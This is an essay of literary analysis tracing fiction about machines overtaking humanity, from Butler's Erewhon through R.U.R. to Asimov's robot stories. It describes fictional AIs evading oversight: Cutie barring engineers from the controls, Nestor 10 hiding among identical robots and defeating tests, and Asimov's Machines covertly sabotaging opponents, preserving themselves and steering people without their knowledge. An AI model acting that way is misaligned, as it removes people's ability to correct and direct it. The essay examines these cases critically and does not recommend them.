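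Even the people in charge of the machines have little freedom. An engine driver can stop his train whenever he pleases, the philosopher says, but he chooses to do so only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys because they provide his food and warmth. The controls work and are within his reach all day, but he has every reason to stop the engine only in the service of the railway.

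Of the three fears, only multiplication is essential to the philosopher's argument, and people make the new machines. He does say that neglected engines "turn churlish and refuse to work at all", but he is describing breakdowns, such as an engine stopping for want of coal, not disobedience. The machines don't unite against people either. Some Erewhonians expect them to fight one another for ever, with people doing most of the fighting for them.

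The philosopher's opponents give the calmest account of the takeover. They expect human bondage to arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and think that most people will accept it in return for better food and cheaper clothes. The philosopher doesn't dispute the forecast. He says only that the thought of machines surpassing his descendants horrifies him as much as learning that any of his ancestors hadn't been human would. Butler is making fun of him, because the philosopher has already argued from evolution that some of them weren't.

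The treatise therefore explains fairly well how people might lose control, but gives a poor reason to object to it. The opponents unintentionally give a better one. They say that people will be happy as long as they remain "in any way profitable to the machines", so that happiness would last only while the machines needed human help.

### The destruction of the machines

The philosopher wants his country to stop all mechanical progress and destroy every invention of the last 300 years, though he would have preferred 500. The Erewhonians settle on 271 after several years of argument about a kind of mangle used by washerwomen. They finally rule that the mangle is dangerous and set the limit just far enough back to ban it. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

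Butler plays the cut-off date for comedy, but it has one advantage. The philosopher has argued that harmless machines can have dangerous descendants, and with a cut-off date nobody has to guess which ones will. It also inevitably condemns some machines that threaten nobody, such as the mangle.

Erewhon can keep its ban because mountains hide it from the rest of the world. If it had industrial neighbours, it would be in the position of the mill owner who holds out. The end of the novel shows that giving up machines has left its people at the mercy of those who kept theirs. Back in England, the narrator proposes to ship the Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland as indentured labour. Atmore points out that this scheme depends on steamships, telegraphs and rifles.

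### Machines as extra limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the philosopher. In the last of the three chapters on *The Machines*, he argues that machines are parts of the human body that lie outside it. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, and a man's memory "goes in his pocketbook". A train is a foot that five hundred people can share. If he is right, machines cannot replace us, because they are part of us, and better machines mean better-equipped people.

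*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines as extra limbs to a second letter that Butler published in The Press in 1865, in which he was much more cheerful about machines. The idea works well for the umbrella, which has one owner and does nothing when he puts it down. It fits a power loom less well, because a worker tends the loom all day but it extends the owner's reach. The defender of machines half admits this when he says that only millionaires have the full set of limbs, and he sees nothing wrong with it. His theory leaves out that a machine serving as one person's limb may control another person's life.

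Calling machines limbs doesn't make them easier to give up either, since people also depend on their limbs. The defender of machines himself fears that they will protect the weak from competition until the human body wastes away. Taylor and Dorin present this as Butler's own worry, but in the novel it is expressed by the machines' only defender. Both Erewhonians expect people to become helpless without machinery. They disagree about whether people will still direct it, and neither has much evidence. The philosopher is more convincing on how competition limits people's choices, and his opponent is right that machines have so far had only the purposes people gave them.

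### How seriously Butler meant it

Soon after *Erewhon* came out, Butler wrote to Darwin to explain himself. He called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel, he wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd claim plausible.

Several reviewers thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denies this and says that he has "the most profound admiration" for Darwin. He hints that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in a different book, which he refuses to name. That book was almost certainly *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler, no relation, defends Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Some of the weak comparisons in the treatise in *Erewhon* are therefore probably deliberate.

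These denials deserve some weight, though Butler had a strong motive to reassure a man he revered. He also kept returning to the joke. In his 1901 preface he recalls rewriting and enlarging the letter for a London paper in 1865, and then again for the novel. He adds that the second view of machines, the one behind the reply about limbs, led him to a theory of heredity that he still thought "quite sound". Butler probably never expected machines to rule the world, but he seems to have believed that they were changing the people who used them.

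Butler's argument doesn't depend on whether he was sincere. Later readers have often taken it literally, including the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who cited *Erewhon* when he discussed machines taking control.

### George Eliot's unconscious machines

George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), contains a short comic dialogue on the same subject, *Shadows of the Coming Race*. The narrator, Theophrastus, is alarmed by a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. His friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation", tells him that machines are only limbs, that they need people to run them, and that "when we cease, they cease."

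Theophrastus replies that machines might come to feed and repair themselves, and finally reproduce by splitting or budding. Natural selection would then drive out people, most of whom would already have grown feeble because the machines had left them so little to do. Unlike Butler's machines, these would not need human help.

Eliot also drops the idea that the machines would be conscious. Theophrastus imagines a parliament of machines that settles the budget by electrical discharge and whose members feel nothing. He even counts this as an advantage, since consciousness makes people noisy and self-important. Butler's philosopher spends most of a chapter arguing that machines might one day have minds, but Eliot shows that he hardly needed to, because unconscious machines could replace people if they survived and multiplied better.

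Theophrastus is much vaguer than Butler about how any of this would happen. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Theophrastus confidently states the results of a process nobody can foresee. Small reads the dialogue as a parody of both the optimist and the alarmist, and the ending supports this. When Trost asks whose premises these are, Theophrastus says that they are floating about in the air like germs and that nobody really believes them.

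Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated, and Small finds that Eliot obviously drew on Edward Bulwer Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), beginning with her title. Butler had faced a similar suspicion. In the preface to his second edition, he complains that people put down *Erewhon*'s success to *The Coming Race*, and insists that he had nearly finished his own book before he saw Lytton's advertised.

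Other writers stayed closer to Butler. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and depend completely on a machine that breaks down. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), robots from another planet laugh at humans for believing they are the masters of their technology. One robot sums up Butler's theory in broken English: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

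### The Butlerian Jihad

The best-known descendant of Butler's story is the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), a holy war that people fought against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots thousands of years before the novel begins. It lasted 93 years and left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The name looks like a tribute to Butler, although Mein-MMO's *Already 102 years before Dune, a shepherd predicted the dangers of AI* notes that Herbert never confirmed it.

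An old woman in Frank Herbert's *Dune* explains that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. In a later book, the emperor Leto says that the war was against "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". The essayist Gwern argues in *Dune notes* that the original novels do not describe the machine rebellion that many readers assume took place. The prequels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, written after Frank Herbert's death, do feature a machine ruler, called Omnius, that enslaves humanity.

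Gwern's best evidence is Alia, a character who has inherited her ancestors' memories. She wishes for an obedient machine to advise her and thinks, "You could never distrust a machine." She would hardly think so if she remembered machines trying to wipe out humanity. Gwern's claim that people fighting for survival would not have needed rousing speeches is less convincing, because people in real wars of survival have made plenty of them.

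On this reading, Herbert's machines resemble Butler's because people give up their independence for convenience. But the masters in *Dune* are human. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* describes them as a ruling class of technocrats, and suggests that the war was also a handy way for Herbert to keep AI out of a story about human power. Butler's Erewhonians barely consider the danger of human masters, although the man who admires millionaires for their extra limbs comes close.

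The Erewhonians forbid machines by date, whereas Herbert's commandment in *Dune* forbids only machines made in the likeness of a human mind, so people can keep their spaceships. Someone then has to decide which machines are too like a mind. People called mentats train themselves to do the work of computers, and the powerful come to depend on them instead. The ban hasn't made people free, since an emperor and a few noble families rule most of them. It doesn't last either. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the inventors of the planet Ix are trying to build weapons that hunt on their own, and a young woman has a vision of machines closing in on the last human beings.

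## R.U.R.: workers who revolt and cannot reproduce

Butler's Erewhonians fight civil wars over their machines, but in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) hardly anyone dares to suggest giving up robots. Dr Gall, one of the scientists who make them, expects the robots to bring humanity to an end, but he says people would stone anyone who asked for production to stop, because having robots do the work is so convenient.

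R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company on a remote island that makes living workers and ships them worldwide. The robots revolt and kill everyone except a builder called Alquist, and only then learn that they can't make more robots. The play soon reached New York, and Reilly (2011) cites a New York Times review of October 1922 titled "A Czechoslovak Frankenstein".

English-speaking audiences got to know the play through Paul Selver's translations, which differ a good deal from the Czech. The acting text that Selver prepared with Nigel Playfair, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), leaves out much of Čapek's original *RUR*, including a robot leader called Damon. These cuts change who seems to have started the revolt. Selver may not deserve all the blame, since a class blog's post *RUR* (2013) quotes the scholar Robert Philmus calling the result "translation by committee",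 and Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) counts three English versions.

### Workers with nothing unnecessary

Čapek's robots are made of flesh. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry. He wants to prove that God is unnecessary by making a man, even with tonsils and an appendix, but the man he spends ten years making lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, thinks the human body is too complicated. He leaves out everything that doesn't help a worker weave or add up figures, such as feeling happy, playing music and going for walks. Harry Domin, the general manager, explains that the best worker is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest".

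The factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand robots at a time. It has vats for livers and brains and a spinning mill for nerves, and in the Czech text an assembly line puts the parts together, as in a car factory. The better robots last about twenty years. They remember everything but never invent anything, so Domin thinks they would do well as university teachers. People came to imagine Čapek's robots as metal bodies full of wires and cogwheels, and he protested in the article *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, which appeared in English in 1996.

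Human workers cannot compete with the company's robots on price. A robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, and replaces two and a half workers. To match that, a person would have to work for three-tenths of a cent an hour, or three cents for a ten-hour day. Bread costs two cents a pound, so a day's pay would buy a pound and a half. Domin admits that every worker in the world will lose their job, but he promises that within ten years goods will be so plentiful that nobody will need to work. In the Czech text, he adds that terrible things may happen first.

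Helena Glory, the president's daughter, comes to the island to free the robots on behalf of a humanitarian league. She takes Domin's typist, Sulla, for a woman and refuses to believe she is a robot, so Domin offers to have Sulla cut open as proof. Sulla does not object and says only that she would cease to move. Helena then meets the human managers, mistakes them for robots, and makes a passionate speech to them about their oppression.

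The scene is funny, but it also shows how little the managers know. When Helena asks Domin how he can be sure that robots have no soul, he asks whether she has ever seen the inside of one. Looking inside would show her how few parts a robot has, but not what it can feel.

### Radius and the stamping mill

Some robots refuse to work even before Helena arrives. Occasionally one throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "robot's cramp" and assume it is a manufacturing fault. Helena thinks it may be the beginning of a soul, but nobody can find out because the managers send the affected robots to the stamping mill to be ground up.

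Ten years later Helena is married to Domin, and a robot called Radius has smashed the statues in her house. Gall has given Radius an unusually good brain, and Helena has put him in charge of the library, hoping he will prove to the world that robots are people's equals. He tells her, "I won't work for you," and asks her to send him to the stamping mill. In the Czech text she tells him that nobody would give him orders and that he would be like the humans. Radius wants to be people's master rather than their equal, whereas Frankenstein's creature offered to go away.

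Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, points out that in this conversation Radius leaves out the word "I" when he says that he wants no master, and first uses it when he says that he wants to be master of people. Czech speakers can omit the word because the verb shows who is speaking, but English can't easily reproduce the difference. Kinyon connects the change with the German philosopher Hegel, who thought that someone becomes fully conscious of himself by risking his life to make another person recognise him. On this reading, Radius is willing to die for prestige, whereas Sulla was willing to be cut open because death meant nothing to her.

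The 1923 English version makes Radius less brave. In it, Gall tells him that the mill will kill him painfully, listens to his heart, and finds it fluttering "like a human heart". In the Czech version, Gall only examines his pupils and pricks his hand with a needle, and nothing shows that Radius is bluffing.

In both versions the threat of the mill is nearly useless for controlling robots, because an ordinary robot doesn't mind being destroyed. The threat could work only on a robot human enough to fear death, and in this play those are the robots most likely to rebel. The mill can still remove a dangerous robot if the managers use it. But Helena writes a note to save Radius, against a strict company rule, and when he later leads the robots besieging the house, she stops one of the managers from shooting him.

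### The revolt and the national robots

People taught the robots to fight. When workers rose against the robots and smashed them, other people gave the robots guns to defend themselves, and governments then bought robots as soldiers. By the second act, robot troops in the Balkans have murdered more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. Newspapers report these killings before any robot has declared war on humanity.

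The robots set up their first organisation at the French port of Le Havre. The managers hear of it from the last ship to reach the island, and then there is no post for a week. When the mail boat comes in exactly on time, they drink to the end of the revolt. Dr Hallemeier, who oversees the robots' training, declares that if the timetable holds good, so do human laws. But the boat carries nothing except bundles of a robot manifesto. It was on time because robots are punctual, and the managers had wrongly taken this as a sign that people were still in charge.

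The manifesto calls humans parasites and orders robots everywhere to kill them, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. It is worded like a military order, to be carried out on receipt. This may explain how so many robots revolt although most have no will of their own. An ordinary robot that follows the manifesto may simply be obeying a new commander, not refusing to obey. Čapek doesn't say this outright, but the robots do stop and restart work when a factory whistle sounds.

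Just before the managers read the manifesto, Domin announces his plan to prevent another revolt. The company will stop making "universal" robots and open a factory in every country, each producing robots of a different colour and language. People will encourage misunderstandings between the robots until each one hates every robot with another factory's mark. Domin thinks this would keep humanity safe for the hundred years he wants it to have to develop.

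Domin's plan makes some sense, since rulers have often kept subject peoples weak by setting them against each other. But it depends on robots being unable to understand one another, and Sulla already knows four languages. It also depends on hatred, which ordinary robots can't feel. Domin would have to make them more like Radius before they could hate foreign robots, and Radius has chosen to hate people instead. Even if the plan worked, people would live among millions of armed robots who wanted to fight each other.

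The English version confusingly calls the group at Le Havre the first "National" robot organisation and, a few minutes later, the first "International" one. The Czech word is *rasová*, "racial". The robots have united as a single race, and Domin wants to divide them into nations.

### The burnt formula

The managers believe they still have the advantage, because robots come only from the factory and the factory depends on old Rossum's manuscript, which is in Domin's safe. If the revolt spreads to the island, they plan to escape on a gunboat with the manuscript and wait for the robots to beg for it. Butler's steam engines also depended on instructions that people kept, but his philosopher never considered using those instructions as leverage.

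The manuscript can't deter the robots, because they don't know that they need it. The manifesto tells them to save the factories, as if those would be enough to make more robots. Domin hasn't told Helena about the plan either, since he doesn't want to worry her. She hates the factory because women all over the world have stopped having children. On the morning of the attack, she burns both copies of the formula.

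When the robots surround the house, Busman, the commercial manager, proposes selling them the manuscript in return for safe passage. He also wants to blow up the factory from the ship afterwards, but Domin forbids this as dishonest. They vote to sell, then discover that the manuscript is gone. Busman runs out to offer the robots half a billion in cash, touches the fence his own side has electrified, and dies. Ten years earlier, Hallemeier had told Helena that wages would be useless to robots because there was nothing they wanted to buy.

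In the Czech original, the managers briefly find some comfort in what Helena has done. They reason that no robot will be left in twenty years, so humanity can start again even if only a few savages survive on some small island. Their reasoning is sound, but the robots later search the whole world and find nobody.

A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and filled every storehouse with goods for future generations, but they can't produce those generations. Their machines turn out only shapeless lumps of flesh. "Teach us to multiply or we perish," one of them tells Alquist, whom they spared because he works with his hands. They offer him the whole earth for the formula. Frankenstein's creature likewise could kill Victor's friends but couldn't build himself a mate. The robots are worse off because Alquist, unlike Victor, doesn't know how to make what they need.

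### Why people stop having children

Humanity is dying out before the robots attack. In one week, the newspapers report no births anywhere in the world. Gall says that the number of robots has made people superfluous, and that it almost looks as if Nature had taken offence. Nana, Helena's old servant, calls it a punishment from God. In the Czech text, Alquist says more angrily that robots have turned the world into an idle paradise, and that women won't bear children to men nobody needs. The English version omits his explanation.

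None of this explains how births could stop completely. Alquist's theory is the most plausible, because people who feel useless might well have fewer children, but some would surely have them anyway. The sterility works better as a parallel to the robots. Young Rossum left out whatever didn't help a robot work, including the ability to have children, and then the robots took over the work and people became infertile too. The parallel is clearer in the Czech original, where Hallemeier forces flowers to grow quickly and they turn out to be sterile. Helena asks Gall about them shortly before she burns the formula.

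The revolt therefore only hastens human extinction. Even if the robots had always obeyed, nobody would have been left to give them orders after about a lifetime. Cave and Dihal's pairing of ease with obsolescence fits this part of the play better than the fear of uprising does.

### Who is to blame

With robots surrounding the house, the managers argue about who is to blame for the revolt. Gall confesses that three years earlier he began secretly altering the robots' bodies, mainly to make them more excitable. Helena says he did it because she had asked him to give them souls. She had hoped the robots would hate people less if they were a little more human. Domin replies that nobody can hate people more than people do.

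Busman doesn't think Gall's changes matter, since he altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. But a few hundred could be enough if the others follow orders, and Radius, who leads the attack on the house, is one of those he altered. The Czech original has another possible instigator in Damon, Gall's best robot, who went to Le Havre, where the robots founded their organisation, and later represents the robot government. Kinyon attributes the manifesto to Radius, but Damon seems the more likely author, since Radius was working in a library on the island. The English version leaves Damon out, so its audiences had less reason to doubt Busman.

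Gall himself blames Europe for teaching robots to fight. That training explains how the robots could win, and perhaps where they learned to kill civilians, but not why they turned on the people giving the orders. In the Czech text, one robot tells Alquist that they had to become masters because humans gave them weapons. That sounds more like an excuse than a reason, though he could have learned everything else he says from the history books in Radius's library.

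Alquist blames the revolt on the shareholders' dividends, while Busman blames it on demand. Busman says everyone wanted robots, and the managers chatted about progress while the orders carried them along like an avalanche. He thinks robots were bound to revolt once they were stronger than people. His own figures imply a few hundred million robots, when nearly two billion people were alive in 1920, so numbers alone can't explain the revolt. The robots also had the weapons, ships and railways, but people had handed these over for the same reason they bought the robots.

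The English and Czech versions assign blame differently. In the English, Gall says that universities are petitioning for fewer robots, but shareholders refuse and governments want bigger armies. In the Czech, he instead blames Domin's idealism and says that people with ideas shouldn't have any influence on the world. Domin isn't motivated by money. Even with the robots at the gate, he defends his worthy dream of freeing people from degrading work.

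Gall's alterations are probably the immediate cause of the revolt, since without them no robot would have given the order. But demand for robots did more damage overall. It put them in every army and factory, made it unthinkable to stop producing them, and would have ended the human race even without a revolt. The greed that Alquist complains of explains only part of this demand, because the customers also included people who wanted cheap bread and cloth. Čapek refused to choose a culprit. In a 1923 reply to London critics, he wrote that nearly all his characters, including the robots, were right in their own way.

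### Damon, Primus and Helena

Kinyon sees the robots becoming human through the way they face death. Damon's change comes after the revolt, when he demands that Alquist experiment on living robots to rediscover the formula. Alquist chooses him, and Damon asks, "Why me?" He goes anyway and shouts at Alquist to keep cutting, then staggers out in a bloody sheet and says that he wants to live. Kinyon argues that Damon begins as a spokesman for duty and discovers under the knife that he is a particular person with something to lose. The change is convincing because Damon had found the experiments reasonable when they applied to robots in general. In the English version, Radius takes Damon's place and Alquist loses his nerve before making a cut.

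Gall's other robots include Primus and a beautiful robot, named after Helena, whom Gall considers useless because she can't work. Alquist hears them laughing together and tests them by threatening to dissect her. Primus offers to die in her place, and when Alquist accepts, she offers to die in his. Unlike Radius, who risked death to rule others, and Damon, who risked it for his people, these two risk it for each other. Alquist lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve.

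The English version ends there. In the Czech version, Alquist reads aloud from Genesis, where God tells the first couple to be fruitful and multiply, and rejoices that life will not perish. But nothing in the play suggests that the couple can have children. Young Rossum left out the organs they would need, and earlier in the Czech version Gall says that his robot Helena will never be a mother. Alquist has seen two robots fall in love and trusts that a miracle will give them children.

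Kinyon finds the speech troubling for another reason. The passage from Genesis also tells humans to rule over the animals, and the Czech verb for "rule" is related to *pán*, "master", which is what Radius wanted to be. She thinks the new race may repeat the violence of the old one. This is possible, although Alquist also says that the cities and factories will be of no use to the couple, which makes conquest seem less likely. Čapek had doubts of his own, and told his future wife Olga that he had been unwell and had searched almost frantically for an ending of agreement and love.

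### Robots as slaves and workers

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the unpaid work that peasants owed to their lords. Čapek had thought of calling his creatures *labori*, from the Latin for "work", but found the name too bookish, and his brother Josef, a painter, suggested *roboti*. Peasants in Bohemia rose against *robota* in 1775, and the duty wasn't abolished until 1848. After the robots win, Radius uses a verb from the same root when he tells Alquist that he will have to work for them.

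Several scholars argue that stories about robot revolts repeat older fears about slaves and workers. Kevin LaGrandeur, in *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2013), starts from Aristotle, who wrote that masters would need no slaves if tools could work by themselves. LaGrandeur sees the artificial servant as an extension of its maker's power. The more it can do, the more its master depends on it, until it is hard to say which of them is in control. Domin's customers are an example, since they gave robots all their work and then all their weapons.

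Louis Chude-Sokei, in *The Sound of Culture* (2016), shows that people also likened Black people to machines. One example is Joice Heth, an elderly Black woman whom the American showman P. T. Barnum exhibited in the 1830s. A rumour that she was really an automaton made of whalebone and rubber helped to sell tickets. Slaveholders had treated people as machines long before writers imagined humanlike robots, and Canning had already used Frankenstein's creature as an argument against freeing slaves. Dihal's chapter "Enslaved Minds" (2020) argues that stories of AI revolt repeat a contradiction of slavery, in which the owners want a servant with human intelligence but deny that it has any claim to be treated as human.

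*R.U.R.* gives good support for reading the robots as slaves. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots, Domin corrects her, saying it bought them. Her league resembles the societies that campaigned against slavery, and in the Czech text even kindly Alquist calls the robots slaves.

The comparison with factory workers is less straightforward. The manifesto imitates the communist call to the workers of the world, and Kinyon connects it with a 1924 essay in which Čapek accused communism of wanting power instead of offering help. But the first workers to rebel in the play are human. The robots act as strike-breakers, shooting them and helping to crush the workers' movement, and adopt its language only later.

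The main objection to this approach is that it explains where the image of the robot revolt came from, but not whether a real machine would be safe. Slaveholders were right to expect revolts, so even a fear with a shameful origin can be accurate. We also can't assume that a machine would rebel for the reasons enslaved people had, such as pain, separation from their families and the knowledge that others were free. It might have no such reasons, or it might do harm without any grievance, as Goethe's broom did. Asimov, who was tired of robots that turned on their makers, thought a robot's safety depended on what engineers built into it.

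Given this history, the number of these stories is poor evidence about machines. If a hundred writers all borrowed from the same slave revolts, their agreement is little better evidence than a single story. The history also makes Helena's question to Domin harder to dismiss, because slaveholders, too, were often sure they knew what the people they owned could feel.

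## Asimov and Williamson: obedience built into the machine

Isaac Asimov began reading science fiction magazines in the 1930s and soon tired of their robot stories. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he summed up the usual plot as "robots were created and destroyed their creator", and repeated the phrase three times to show how dull the plot had become. He blamed *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, which he read as versions of the Faust legend, in which a scholar seeks forbidden knowledge and suffers for it. That reading doesn't quite fit *R.U.R.*, because old Rossum is long dead when the robots revolt.

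Asimov's practical objection was that people put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers, so anyone able to build a thinking robot would surely build safeguards into its thoughts. He admitted that the safeguards might not be perfect. The comparison also ignores the fact that a robot, unlike a knife, can think about its safeguards. Asimov's robots do this often, and most of the trouble in his stories starts when they do.

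Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of harmless robots. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942), a robot built for the moon gets lost on Earth and only wants to get back to work, but people run from it and one man shoots at it. An Aberystwyth University account of technophobia quotes a later definition of the complex, "the unreasoning human fear of robots". Asimov's stories don't always treat the fear as unreasoning. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a mathematician accuses the company's best robot psychologist of having the complex, but her worry turns out to be justified.

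### The Three Laws of Robotics

Asimov first set out the Laws in full in *Runaround* (1942). Every robot from his fictional manufacturer, United States Robots and Mechanical Men, has them built into its brain:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

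The Laws rank obedience above the robot's survival, so a person can order a robot to walk into a furnace. But they rank human safety above obedience, so the robot must refuse an order to push somebody else in. The Laws therefore require refusal whenever an order would hurt someone, and the robot has to judge when that is.

The ranking is also less strict than it looks, because each Law acts on the robot as a force that can be stronger or weaker. In *Runaround*, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order is casual, and Speedy has an unusually strong Third Law. The danger pushes him back harder as he gets closer, so he circles the pool at the distance where that push balances the order. Powell breaks the deadlock by putting his own life in danger, which brings the First Law into play. Donovan then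 sends Speedy to another pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

### A robot that denies its makers

In "Reason" (1941), which Asimov reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), Powell and Donovan assemble a robot called QT-1, or Cutie, to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. A week later, Cutie tells them he doesn't believe they made him. Like Descartes, he starts from the certainty that he exists because he thinks. He then argues that no being can create another superior to itself, and that people are inferior to him because they are soft, need feeding and fall unconscious every day, while he is strong and always awake. He concludes that something greater made him, and decides it is the station's energy converter, which he calls the Master.

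The weak point is the premise about superior beings, which Cutie considers self-evident and never tests. The engineers build another robot in front of him, but he replies that they have only put together parts the Master made. They tell him to read the station's books, and he says the Master supplied those for simpler minds. Powell complains that you can prove anything by logic if you choose the right starting assumptions.

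Cutie soon wins over the other robots, who kneel to the converter and call Cutie its prophet. When Donovan spits at part of the machinery, two of them carry him upstairs, and Cutie bars both men from the controls. The robots are now refusing orders together. An electron storm is approaching, and if it knocks the beam even slightly off target, hundreds of square miles of Earth will burn. Cutie holds the beam steadier than Powell has ever seen it held.

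Powell concludes that Cutie was following the First Law all along, because keeping clumsy humans away from the controls protected people on Earth, and that outranks obedience. Donovan objects that Cutie doesn't believe in Earth. Powell thinks the Law works whether Cutie knows it or not, but it is hard to see how it could make him guard people he believes don't exist. Cutie gives a simpler explanation, that he kept the dials in balance because the Master wanted it. Balancing the dials also keeps the beam on target, so if Cutie is right, Earth survived because his religion happened to require the same actions as his job.

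Powell is so relieved that he suggests sending each new QT model to learn the cult from Cutie before it takes over another station. Frankenstein's creature argued that Victor owed him something because Victor had made him. Cutie denies that people made him and so believes he owes them nothing, though he kindly offers to provide them with food and clothing until they die.

### One robot among sixty-three

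"Little Lost Robot" takes place at Hyper Base, where physicists often work briefly in weak gamma radiation. The dose is harmless to them, but ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. The government therefore has U.S. Robots secretly make a few robots of the NS-2 model, called Nestors, with a shortened First Law that forbids them to harm a person but no longer requires them to prevent harm.

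Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is appalled. She points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight. Letting go would not break the Law, because the robot could still save him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and do nothing.

A tired physicist, Gerald Black, swears at one of these robots, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It hides on a ship among 62 ordinary robots that look just like it. All 63 deny being the missing one, and five hours of interviews reveal nothing. Calvin wants to destroy them all, but they cost $30,000 each, or nearly $2 million in all, so the company insists on tests.

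| Test | What the testers expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A weight falls towards a man, and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment | Ordinary robots jump to save him, while Nestor 10 reacts late | All 63 jump in time, on each of ten trials |
| The same, with electric cables in the way that the robots believe will kill them | Ordinary robots jump anyway, while Nestor 10 stays seated | Nobody moves |
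| The same, with Calvin in the chair and harmless infrared in the way, which the testers have described as deadly gamma rays | Ordinary robots stay seated, while Nestor 10 jumps | Only Nestor 10 moves |

The first test fails because Nestor 10 can choose to do what the other robots have to do. A person's deliberate movement is slower than a reflex, but in Asimov's robots the two are equally fast, so timing the robots doesn't help identify Nestor 10.

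The cables are a better test, since Nestor 10 can't copy a robot that runs to its death without expecting to die himself. But he gets the other robots to act as he does. The night before the test, one of the robots argues that a robot that dies on the way to the man won't save him, and won't be there to save anyone else later. The rest find this reasonable, and afterwards none of them can say whose idea it was. The argument is sound and follows from the First Law, so sixty-two loyal robots unknowingly protect a dangerous one. Calvin asks for separate quarters for the robots, but the general in charge says he has nowhere to put them.

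For the last test, Calvin uses Nestor 10's own argument against him. If the robots believe that gamma rays lie in the way, none of them will see any point in jumping. This time the testers make sure that the robots can't talk after hearing about the rays, which are really infrared. Ordinary Nestors can detect radiation but can't tell what kind it is. The modified ones have learned some physics at the base, so Nestor 10 recognises the infrared and knows it is safe. He assumes the others do too and will have to jump, so he jumps, and remembers too late that they don't know what he knows.

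He gives himself away because he is still trying to match the other robots and wrongly predicts what they will do. The shortened First Law doesn't expose him directly. The trick would probably not have worked twice, and it would have failed if he had thought for a second longer.

It is less clear whether Nestor 10 is disobeying at all. Peter Bogert, the mathematician who talks about a Frankenstein complex, says the robot is only carrying out an urgent order to lose itself. Calvin thinks it resents the insults and wants to prove itself cleverer than people. The ending supports both views. As Nestor 10 comes towards Calvin, it mutters that it must not disobey, and that it is powerful and intelligent. It forces her to the ground, and Black saves her with a burst of gamma rays. She believes what was left of the First Law was still holding the robot back.

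Calvin also believes more generally that robots resent taking orders from weaker beings, and that only the First Law makes them "slavish". Without it, she says, the first order anyone gave a robot would get them killed. This is awkward for Asimov, who insisted in 1964 that his robots were machines designed by engineers and not "pseudo-men". If Calvin is right, every robot in the stories would rebel without the First Law, which is close to the plot he was tired of, in which robots turn on their makers.

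### The Machines that manage the world

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four huge computers called the Machines plan the economy for 3.3 billion people. Nobody can check how they work. Mathematicians designed a brain to help them design a more complicated one, then used that one to design the next, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is doing badly. The people responsible often belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects them of disobeying the Machines in order to discredit them, and wants to outlaw the Society.

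Calvin tells him that disobedience wouldn't work, because the Machines would allow for it. For example, if a factory manager always makes 10 per cent more steel than a Machine asks for, and the Machine wants 110 tons, it can ask for 100. She thinks the Machines are causing the failures themselves, to move their opponents into jobs where they can do no damage. In her view, the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole. Destroying the Machines would cause economic chaos, which would harm humanity, so they have to protect themselves first. Self-preservation, the lowest priority in the Three Laws, has become an instrumental goal, useful for almost any other aim.

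Calvin admits this is a guess. Byerley's theory also explains why Society members do badly, since people who ignore good advice usually do worse. Calvin's best evidence is the canal engineer, who insists he followed the Machine's figures and that the Machine later gave different ones, though he has an obvious motive to say so. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about the steel, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would hurt people's pride, which is a kind of harm. But the answer doesn't rule out a fault in the Machine.

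Byerley calls the prospect horrible, and Calvin says it may be wonderful. She says the Machines might decide that people would be happier as farmers or in a rigid caste system, and would then steer them there without telling them. This is hard to reconcile with the Second Law, because people can't overrule a plan they don't know about.

Asimov stated the idea in 1985 as the Zeroth Law, which protects humanity as a whole and outranks the other three Laws. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes both the original Laws and the version with the Zeroth Law in a collection of "constitutions" for robots.

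### Who counts as human

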